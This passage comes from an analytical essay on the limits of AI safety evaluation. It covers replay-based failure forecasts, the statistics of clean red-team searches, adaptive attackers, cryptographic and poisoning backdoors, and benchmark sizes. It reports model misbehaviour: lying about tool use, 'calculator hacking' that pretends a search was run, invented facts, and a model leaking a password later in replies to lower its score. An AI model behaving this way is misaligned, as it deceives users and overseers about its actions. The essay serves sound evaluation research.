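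The training requires measured scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, including the rare kinds, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. It could also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling longer replies. One model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 replies before this training and in none after it.

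### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a popular chatbot already has a sample of what users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with one ChatGPT model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model judged these replies, and the share that failed was the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers checked the forecast by having the same judge examine real conversations with the new model.

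The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The judge looked for 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content, help with violence and lying about tool use. The forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

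Replay also avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ones and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but almost 100% of those from conventional evaluations.

The forecasts were fairly accurate overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

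| Failure | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore couldn't have fitted the forecasts to the results, but the main forecasts weren't made entirely before release.

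The primary hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse, mostly because of invented facts and calculator hacking, where it predicted that the rates would fall and they rose.

The second hypothesis was that replay would do better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had caused earlier models to fail. Replay did better for six of nine kinds of failure (p = 0.047). However, the researchers found and corrected a mistake in the competing forecasts after seeing the results, so they say this test should not count as confirmatory. Using the forecasts made before the release, neither comparison was statistically significant.

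The results look better for failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can identify them before the release. For GPT-5.4 failures whose rate changed by less, the old model's rate was the better forecast in 6 of 9 cases.

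### Why calculator hacking went wrong

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and real failure rates must come from the replay system. They then compared this result with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of changes in what users send. The largest errors came mainly from the replay system. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would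 have been a factor of about 2.5.

They suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the kind that serves users, which they have since changed. Tools are a harder problem. A model working on a computer program may call tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. An untested model also can't safely act on live systems. So they had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, the program's files from that time and records of earlier tool calls. When a judge had to pick the real continuation out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this extra information. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the simulated one about half the time. However, this tests whether the simulation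 looks realistic, which isn't quite the same as whether it gives the right failure rate.

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses replaying public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. This is surprisingly good for messages from 2023 and 2024, but it may not hold for other companies' models, because WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI's models.

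### How rare a new failure could be

The third preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. An automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none, consistent with the hypothesis.

By the rule of three, 700,000 clean tests give a 95% upper bound of about one in 233,000. The threshold of 0.003% is about one in 35,000, nearly seven times higher. Williams and colleagues set it higher because they didn't assume that the audit would notice a new behaviour from a single example. They assumed only that it would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds of behaviour, and divided the 5% chance of error equally among them. The threshold θ is therefore the rate at which one kind of behaviour would have only a 0.5% chance of occurring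 fewer than ten times in N conversations:

Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = 0.005, summed over k from 0 to 9.

For large N, the solution is about 20/N. Requiring ten examples instead of one raises the rule of three's 3/N to 15.7/N, and allowing for ten kinds of behaviour raises it to 20/N.

This is a sensible correction for a judge that isn't looking for anything in particular, and it makes explicit an assumption left implicit in the simple formula. But there is little evidence that the audit always notices ten examples. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and Williams and colleagues describe this as limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour. The threshold also applies to each kind of behaviour separately, so ten kinds just below it could together affect almost 29 replies in 100,000.

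The forecasts made before release came from smaller samples. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A replay of 200,000 messages would miss a failure at exactly that rate 37% of the time. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

### Reading rates off difficult prompts

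The challenging prompts show what happens when someone estimates failure rates in use from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI introduced them because its models had nearly perfect scores on an earlier set. The table compares the share of these prompts that caused a failure with the failure rate in real conversations, for three kinds of failure that Williams and colleagues measured in all four models.

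| Failure and where it was measured | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content, difficult prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hateful content, per 100,000 real replies | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime, difficult prompts | 11.4% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Help with non-violent crime, per 100,000 real replies | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
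| Extremism, difficult prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extremism, per 100,000 real replies | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Difficult prompts are chosen to cause failures, so models fail on them more often than in use, but dividing by a constant doesn't reliably convert one rate into the other. For hateful content, the rate on difficult prompts was about 1,000 times the rate in use for GPT-5, but only about 120 times for GPT-5.2. Fitting a separate curve for each kind of failure didn't solve the problem. For non-violent crime, the fitted curve gave 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, a sixteenth of the real rate.

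The extremism rows are the most relevant to a search that finds nothing, because no difficult prompt produced an extremist answer from any of the four models, yet each model produced some in real use. The rate in real use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The prompts were a fixed set rather than a live search, but here too nobody knows the density ratio between real messages and test prompts, so finding no failures in the tests puts no bound on failures in use.

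The prompts may still be useful for finding weaknesses. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on a later OpenAI model, thezvi welcomes the move towards measuring behaviour in actual traffic, arguing that it matters little if someone can trick a model into hateful statements as long as such outputs are rare in practice. That seems reasonable for hateful statements, but it doesn't work for the poison gas recipe, where one success may be enough.

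### Attackers who change their prompts

Neither method covers an attacker who adapts to the new model. A replay keeps the user's last message the same, whatever the new model would have said earlier, and generates only one new reply. The old conversations may include jailbreaks, but people wrote those for the old model. After the release, an attacker can read the new model's refusals, try something else, and share whatever works. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do, and OpenAI describes replay as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement.

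Jones and colleagues likewise limit their forecasts of misuse to attackers who don't adapt. Their 100,000 prompts on a topic all came from the same instructions to the same model, so the forecast covers an attacker who sends more prompts of the same kind. Even for such an attacker, the aggregate risk leaves out repeated attempts at the same request. An attacker who sends the request 100 times, with a one in 60 chance each time, has about an 81% chance of getting the recipe at least once.

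The forecasts can help a red-teamer plan a search, though. Jones and colleagues imagined someone with a fixed budget choosing between a cheap model and a better but more expensive one to write attack prompts. Forecasts from small samples picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the highest elicitation probabilities under the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

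They also considered optimising prompts directly to find rare failures, but expected this to produce both false alarms and missed failures. An optimiser can find a failure so rare that no user would ever meet it, which is a false alarm when forecasting ordinary use. It can also miss a failure because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the best prompt.

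## What it shows when an optimiser finds no failure

When an optimiser finds no failure, the system may have none or the optimiser may have missed them. In control engineering, *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) treats a search as inconclusive if someone stops it before it finds a counterexample. Repeating the search gives an exact bound on the optimiser's chance of finding a failure, not on the system's failure rate.

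### What thirty clean restarts can bound

Suppose a tester runs an optimiser against the chatbot 30 times, with 10,000 prompts per run. Each run starts from a new random prompt and uses nothing from earlier runs. None gets the recipe. Let q be the chance that a run succeeds. All 30 fail with probability (1 − q)³⁰, so the equation for random tests applies with q in place of p. The 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

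This calculation counts each whole run as one test. It assumes only that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of finding a failure, so the optimiser can use earlier answers within a run in any way. A tester who counts prompts instead of runs has 300,000 clean tests and might report a failure rate below one in 100,000. The data don't support that figure, because the optimiser chooses prompts based on earlier answers, so the prompts within a run aren't independent tests.

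The bound on q doesn't limit the size of F. For the chatbot that fails on one of 10¹² strings and refuses all the others equally firmly, a run of 10,000 prompts succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸, so 30 clean runs are almost certain although F isn't empty. F can also be large. If the optimiser writes only in English and the chatbot fails on every prompt in another language but on none in English, q is zero even if half of the users write in that other language.

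The value of q depends on the attacker as well as the target. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports repeated automated attacks on one system known to be vulnerable. Attacks by Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85% of runs, and attacks by GPT-4o-mini in 56%. A tester who ran GPT-4o-mini once would have had a 44% chance of missing a full break-in that was possible.

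Randomness in the model's answers lowers q further. If a prompt produces the recipe one time in 100 and the optimiser tries it only once, the run will usually find no failure.

Many testers improve their optimiser after each run, so the runs no longer share a single q. The 9.5% still bounds the average chance of success over the 30 runs already made. Let qᵢ be the chance that run i succeeds, given everything the tester had learned by then. There is at most a 5% chance that every run fails and the product of the factors (1 − qᵢ) is 5% or less. If the product is above 5%, the average of the qᵢ is below 9.5%, because a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean. The bound does not cover the next run, which uses the latest improvements and could have any chance of success.

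Even with a fixed optimiser, 9.5% is a weak limit. If q is 9.5%, someone who makes ten runs with the same optimiser has a 63% chance of getting the recipe. To show at 95% confidence that ten runs have less than a 5% chance of getting it, the tester needs about 585 restarts that all fail to produce the recipe, or nearly six million prompts.

### How far an attacker moves from the tests

Suppose three million random tests drawn from Q produce no failures, which shows that the failure rate Q(F) is at most p, where p is one in a million. How much this bound limits an attacker's chances depends on how far the attacker's prompts depart from Q.

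An attacker who only draws N prompts from Q succeeds with probability at most Np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If p is one in a million, an attacker who draws a thousand prompts has at most a one in 1,000 chance of success.

Suppose the attacker favours unusual prompts, but never makes one more than M times as likely as it is under Q. By the density-ratio inequality, each prompt fails with probability at most Mp, so over N prompts the attacker succeeds with probability at most NMp. For M = 100 and a thousand prompts, the bound is 10%. It still holds if the attacker learns from earlier answers, provided that, given those answers, no new prompt is more than M times as likely as it is under Q.

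An attacker who optimises ends up sending a single prompt x, for which the density ratio is 1/Q(x) and the bound becomes p/Q(x). If x has 20 words, each with a one in 100 chance under Q, then Q(x) is 10⁻⁴⁰ and the bound is 10³⁴, which rules out nothing. The bound is informative only when Q(x) is larger than p, in which case the three million tests had at least a 95% chance of including x.

### Systems that agree on every prompt tried

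A better search strategy can't solve this problem in general. As with a fixed set of tests, a chatbot could pass on every prompt the search sends and fail on one it never sends. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a search that makes no random choices will send the same prompts whenever it receives the same answers.

A search that makes random choices might find that one prompt by chance. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, therefore places the failing prompts at random, so that every prompt the search could choose has the same probability ε of being one of them. Passing answers then give no hint of where the failures are. A search that sends m prompts finds a failure with probability at most mε, however it uses the answers, and even a sophisticated optimiser does no better than random guessing. If ε is one in a million,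 a search that sends 10,000 prompts has at most a 1% chance of finding a failure.

This construction is a worst case. Real failures tend to share a topic or a style of wording, and refusals often weaken near them, which gives an optimiser a signal to follow. Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive search does better than random sampling on systems that weren't designed to defeat it. In this construction, failing prompts are as rare for users, on average, as they are for the tester. They can be common in use but invisible in testing only if someone holds a secret that the tester lacks.

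The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe depends on such a secret. In a simplified version of their loan example, the program treats the last few digits of each application as a digital signature on the rest, and reverses its decision if the signature is valid. To find an application on which the backdoor changes the decision, someone without the key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible even for someone who has already seen several working backdoored applications.

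Inspecting the program's internals doesn't always help. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a dishonest trainer who follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest model, even given the full model and all the training data. Undetectable backdoors are also an obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a backdoored version could pass every efficient test that the honest one passes, although every input would have a failing input close by.

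A language model's developer usually isn't trying to hide failures, but an outsider might slip bad examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of such examples can't have the same protection. A training procedure that installs the trigger has in effect learned it from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples could learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker.

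This is reassuring about one route, but it doesn't make a clean search more informative. The defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers, and a tester whose search found nothing has none. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a known kind of trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves results only about reconstruction.

### Smooth functions and hidden bumps

A search can prove that there are no failures if the tester knows a limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes between inputs. Suppose every input has a score, an input fails if its score is above a threshold, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs (a Lipschitz condition). If an input scores g below the threshold, no input less than g/L away from it can fail. If these safe regions cover the whole input space, F is empty, regardless of how the tester chose the inputs.

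The trouble is the number of inputs needed. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, studied how many measurements it takes to find a value close to a function's maximum and prove that it is close. One motivating example is a safety calculation in nuclear engineering, where a higher output means a greater hazard and the authorities may want proof of the worst case.

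Completely flat functions show the difference between finding and proving most clearly. One measurement finds the maximum, because every point is a maximum. But to prove that no "hidden bump" rises more than ε above it, the tester needs about

(L/ε)^d

measurements, where d is the number of dimensions. A bump of height ε can be as narrow as ε/L in each direction, so the tester must check points about that far apart. With L/ε = 10, this takes 100 measurements in two dimensions and 10¹² in twelve. Where the score is far below the failure threshold, the points can be further apart, but the cost still grows exponentially with the dimension. A language model represents each token by hundreds or thousands of numbers, so even a short prompt has far too many dimensions.

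The proof also requires a known value of L, which the search can't provide because an undiscovered bump may be steeper than anything the tester has measured. Nobody has a useful value of L for prompts, and the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried suggest that L would be enormous.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) derives a similar certificate for computer models of physical systems whose states vary continuously. The certificate covers smooth errors but not walls, where the system's behaviour changes abruptly.

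### An estimate of a bound

In image recognition, researchers tried to get around the problem by estimating L. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that works, but a guarantee needs a lower limit, a size below which no change works.

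Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER to estimate this size without running any attack. If the correct label beats a rival by a margin g, and that margin shrinks by at most L per unit of change to the image, then no change smaller than g/L can make the rival win. For example, a margin of 2 and an L of 10 give a safe distance of 0.2. To estimate L, Weng and colleagues measured the margin's slope at random points near the image, then used extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest slopes in the sample to the steepest slope in the neighbourhood.

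*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample. A fragile classifier is modified to first round each pixel's brightness to one of about 255 levels, which hardly alters the picture. Its output then changes in steps. Almost every random point lies on a flat part between steps, so every measured slope is zero and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust. But it is still about as fragile as before, since a change large enough to cross a few steps can alter the label.

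Goodfellow answered the objection that CLEVER was never meant for a staircase, which isn't Lipschitz, by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random points almost never land on one. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the sampling missed the steep parts.

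Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented the score, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that it was a tool for designers, who can see that their own network contains a rounding step and can calculate slopes as if that step left the image unchanged. The researchers tried this on a large image classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that hide slopes. For the label most likely to replace the correct one, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with image compression, so the hidden slopes no longer raised the score.

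The reply deals with the staircase only because the designer knows where it is. The estimate is still not a guarantee. The prompt forecasts in the previous section can go wrong in the same way.

### Basins that no search has reached

Optimisation researchers can estimate more directly what they have missed. To find the lowest point of a function with many valleys, a multistart program chooses a random starting point, moves downhill until it reaches a bottom, and repeats. The starting points that lead to the same bottom form a basin. After n searches have found w different bottoms, the researchers want to estimate the share of the space that belongs to basins no search has reached.

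Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods*, start from the belief that every number of basins is equally plausible, as is every way of dividing the space among them. The expected unseen share is then

w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For 100 searches that found 10 bottoms, this is 110/9,900, or about 1.1%. The expected total number of basins is

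w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2),

which is 990/88, or 11.25. On the same assumptions, the chance that the program has found every basin is only 33%. So the unseen basins probably take up very little space, but there are two chances in three that at least one exists. An absence claim needs there to be no unseen basin with a failure in it, however small.

These formulas require each search to be an independent draw with a fixed chance of ending in each basin, so the starting points must be random. Boender and Rinnooy Kan note that the starting points can follow a non-uniform distribution if it stays fixed, but the 1.1% is then a share of that distribution. If the program instead starts each search close to its best earlier result, most searches will end in the same basin. A hundred searches that all end in one basin give an estimated unseen share of about one in 5,000, even if they explored only a small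 part of the space. Red-teamers who build on their most promising attempts also break this condition.

The estimates can also be used to decide when to stop. One rule is to continue until the expected total number of basins exceeds the number found by less than 0.5. This takes 233 searches with 10 basins found and about two million with 1,000, because the number of searches needed grows with the square of the number of basins found. For this reason, *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) judges such rules inefficient for functions with many minima.

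The rule can still stop a search too soon. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) looks for the six places where an extra atom can settle in a crystal. With random starting points and this rule, about a third of attempts would have missed at least one. Boender and Rinnooy Kan had tried four rules, each based on a different penalty for stopping early. On a test function with ten minima, three ended the search too soon, and the fourth continued for twice as long as necessary.

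A safety tester only needs to find the basins that lead to a failure. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) applies a similar idea to data clustering, where only solutions better than the best so far matter. For failures, the restart bound is simpler and needs no starting belief about basins. If 100 random restarts reach no failure, then at 95% confidence at most 3% of starting points lead to one. The 3% is higher than the 1.1% for all unseen basins because it is a cautious upper limit, while the 1.1% is an average that depends on the starting belief.

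### Defences that only stopped weak optimisers

Searches for failures in image classifiers have often found none because the optimiser was weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of each defence had argued that it resisted attackers with full access to the model.

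Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradients useless, deliberately or by accident. An optimiser that follows gradients then has no reliable direction to move in, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues adapted the optimiser to each defence and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping the image changes within the limits the designers had set. Under these attacks, the six defences classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly when used on their own.

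One of the other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. That classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack, and the new attacks didn't invalidate its designers' claims. Resistance to an optimiser can therefore be real, and these designers had run checks that would have exposed useless gradients.

Athalye and colleagues list five such checks. One is to remove the limit on how much the image may change. The optimiser could then replace the whole image, so it should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the optimiser is at fault. Another is to try 100,000 or more random changes, which shouldn't find adversarial examples where the optimiser found none. The optimiser is also suspect if a single step beats many steps, if an attack without access to the model's internals beats one with access, or if allowing larger changes doesn't help.

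These checks can show that an optimiser is failing, but passing them doesn't prove that it is working. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

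*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 language-model defences it tested, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found success rates near zero.

### What a clean search counts against

Still, a clean search can be much stronger evidence than a clean random sample of the same size. In the earlier example, the chatbot's refusals get slightly less firm with each correct digit, so an optimiser finds the failing string within 120 prompts, while 120 random prompts have about one chance in eight billion of finding it. If the tester knew that refusals would weaken in this way around any failure, 120 clean prompts from the optimiser would rule out a failure. Random sampling would need about three trillion clean prompts for 95% confidence.

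Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this advantage into a formula that counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial. Suppose a campaign succeeds with probability q₁ against a dangerous model and q₀ against an acceptably safe one. Then n independent campaigns that all fail multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single clean campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A tester using a fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 clean answers to learn as much, if the dangerous model fails on one question in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000. Kaur chose these probabilities for illustration, not from measurements of real campaigns.

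Even a campaign with a high success rate can be uninformative. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both dangerous and acceptably safe models, a clean result doesn't change the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur also argues that a clean result is almost no evidence that no method could elicit the behaviour from a model. That claim rules out even failures that the campaign would hardly ever reach, for which q₁ is close to zero.

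A search that finds no failure can also bound the success rate of weaker searchers. A run of 1,000 prompts is the beginning of a run of 10,000 with the same optimiser, so whenever the shorter run succeeds, the longer one does too. The 9.5% bound from 30 restarts therefore also applies to anyone who makes one run with the same optimiser and a smaller budget. Extending it to a different attacker requires evidence that this attacker is no more likely to succeed than the optimiser. An amateur with little time and no access to the model's internals might still find a failure by writing in a language that the optimiser never uses.

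The more likely it is that a chatbot has failures the optimiser can't find, the less a clean search can support the claim that it has none. Suppose a tester initially assigns a 50% probability to the chatbot having no failure mode, 40% to it having one that each run has a one in five chance of finding, and 10% to it having one that the optimiser never finds. Thirty runs would all miss the findable failure mode only about once in 800 times. After 30 clean runs, the probability that the chatbot has no failure mode rises from 50% to 83%. Further clean runs with the same optimiser can't raise it noticeably, because almost all of the remaining 17% is the probability of a failure mode that those runs would never find.

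## How much a clean search is worth, measured on known failures

A clean search is evidence against a failure mode only to the extent that the search would have found it if it were there. The probability that a search finds a failure mode that is present is its detection power. A tester can measure this by running the same search on systems with known failures, but can't infer it from the clean result alone.

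Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign reports the failure mode when it is present, and q₀ the chance of a false alarm, in which the campaign reports the failure mode although it is absent. If the tester's prior probability of absence is θ, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of absence after a clean campaign:

θ(1 − q₀) / (θ(1 − q₀) + (1 − θ)(1 − q₁)).

This is the earlier formula for the probability of perfection, with a campaign replacing the n random tests and an allowance for false alarms. Each independent clean campaign multiplies the odds that the failure mode is present by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), the factor Kaur uses. With Kaur's illustrative values, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, three such campaigns divide those odds by 9³, or 729.

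| Probability that the failure mode is present | After one clean campaign | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 92% | 12% |

The last row is probably the most realistic starting point for the claim that no prompt gets the recipe. In that row, the claim still has a 12% chance of being false even after three excellent campaigns.

The figures for three campaigns also assume that the campaigns don't all miss the same kinds of failure. If q₁ is 0.9 because the team always finds nine out of ten kinds of failure mode and never finds the tenth, three clean campaigns provide no more evidence than one.

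### Planted errors

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed measuring software testers by planting errors in a program, without telling the testers which ones were planted, and counting how many they found. Suppose they find 16 of 20 planted errors and 8 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 80% of the natural errors too, so the program had about ten natural errors and about two remain.

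Planted errors can support a claim that a program has no natural errors. Suppose the testers find all 19 planted errors and no natural one. If the program also had one natural error, exactly as hard to find as the others, each of the 20 would be equally likely to be found last, so the testers would find all the planted errors before the natural one only one time in 20. The result therefore gives 95% confidence that the program has no natural error of that difficulty. This is a stronger claim than any number of random tests could support, and the extra strength comes entirely from assuming that natural and planted errors are equally hard to find.

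The assumption that testers find planted and natural errors at the same rate is hard to defend. Someone planting errors may well choose simple slips, such as a plus sign for a minus, while the natural errors still in a program are the ones its authors and earlier testers overlooked. If testers find 80% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, and they found 8 natural errors, then there were 40 and 32 remain.

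Capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish, estimates the total number of errors without planting any. Two testers search separately. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 25, with 10 found by both, the second tester found half of the first tester's errors. If the second tester also found half of all the errors, there are 50 in total. In general, the estimate is the product of the two testers' counts divided by the number of errors both found.

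Here too, hard errors distort the estimate. Suppose a program has 40 easy errors and 60 hard ones, and each tester finds half of the easy errors but never finds a hard one. The two lists will have about 20 errors each and share about 10, so the estimate is 40, although the program has 100 errors. When neither tester finds anything, the formula divides zero by zero, so capture–recapture can't be used on a clean result.

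### Faults that rarely show

*Software Testability: The New Verification* (Voas and Miller, 1995) defines a program's testability as the probability that a test causes a failure if the program contains a fault. For a fault to cause a failure, the faulty code has to run, it has to corrupt a value, and the corruption has to reach the output. If a faulty line runs on one input in 100, corrupts a value half of the time, and a tenth of the corrupted values affect the output, the fault causes a failure on one input in 2,000. About 6,000 random tests without a failure would then rule it out at 95% confidence.

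An engineer can estimate these three numbers by altering the code and the stored values and measuring how often the output changes. Hamlet and Voas (1993), in *Faults on Its Sleeve*, proposed combining these estimates with ordinary reliability testing. If any fault in a program would very likely affect its output, a modest number of clean tests would be good evidence that the program has no faults.

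Faults that rarely cause a failure are the obstacle here, as they are with the probability of perfection. The engineer's alterations are only a sample of possible faults, and the sample is most likely to misrepresent these.

In *On the Use of Testability Measures for Dependability Assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) accepted that testability can in theory support a conclusion about correctness, but they tightened its definition and argued for using Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the program is correct, instead of quoting a confidence level. They also showed that high testability can be a bad thing. For example, two programs might each have only a 1% chance of being free of faults. If faulty, the first fails on one input in 1,000 and the second on one in 100,000. After 1,000 clean tests of each, the chance that the next input causes a failure is still about one in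 1,000 for the first program and one in 100,000 for the second. The first program has the higher testability but is about 100 times more likely to fail on the next input. High testability helps when there is a good chance that the program has no faults, which is seldom true of complex software and hardly ever true of a language model.

### What a clean benchmark can show

Kaur applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that developers run on a new model. The comparison is between a dangerous model that fails on a share p of prompts and an acceptable one that fails half as often. After n clean prompts, the odds that the model is the dangerous one change by a factor of

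[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows how much a result on 520 prompts changes the odds.

| Failure rate of the dangerous model | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Divides the odds by 14 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | Divides by 3.7 | Divides by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Divides by 1.3 | Multiplies by 1.5 |
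| 1 in 10,000 | Divides by 1.03 | Multiplies by 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Divides by 1.003 | Multiplies by 2.0 |

Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who call them worthless, and stresses that above a failure rate of about one in 750, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true but less striking than it sounds, because at a rate of one in 100 the dangerous model should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure is itself evidence that the model is the safer one.

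When failures are rare, a clean benchmark hardly changes the odds. Kaur calculates the failure rate below which no feasible benchmark is informative:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)),

where N is the largest affordable number of prompts, r is the acceptable model's failure rate divided by the dangerous model's, and τ is the factor by which the odds have to change. With N = 100,000, r = ½ and τ = ½, this is about one in 72,000. For anything rarer, 100,000 clean prompts can't even halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, and a stricter judge that also counts borderline answers could raise the rate above the limit.

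The limit also depends on how many prompts it is feasible to test. OpenAI judged about 1.3 million conversations in its replay study. With three million prompts, the limit falls to about one in two million, which is a big improvement but still far above the failure rate of the chatbot that fails on one string in 10¹².

The required τ should depend on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe before testing, a clean result has to divide the odds of danger by 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the dangerous model fails on one prompt in 100, and 92,097 if it fails on one in 10,000.

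### Eight benchmarks

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to bound the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence, but none has the 2,995 needed to bound it at one in 1,000. If a model has no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the bound is one in 701. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench.

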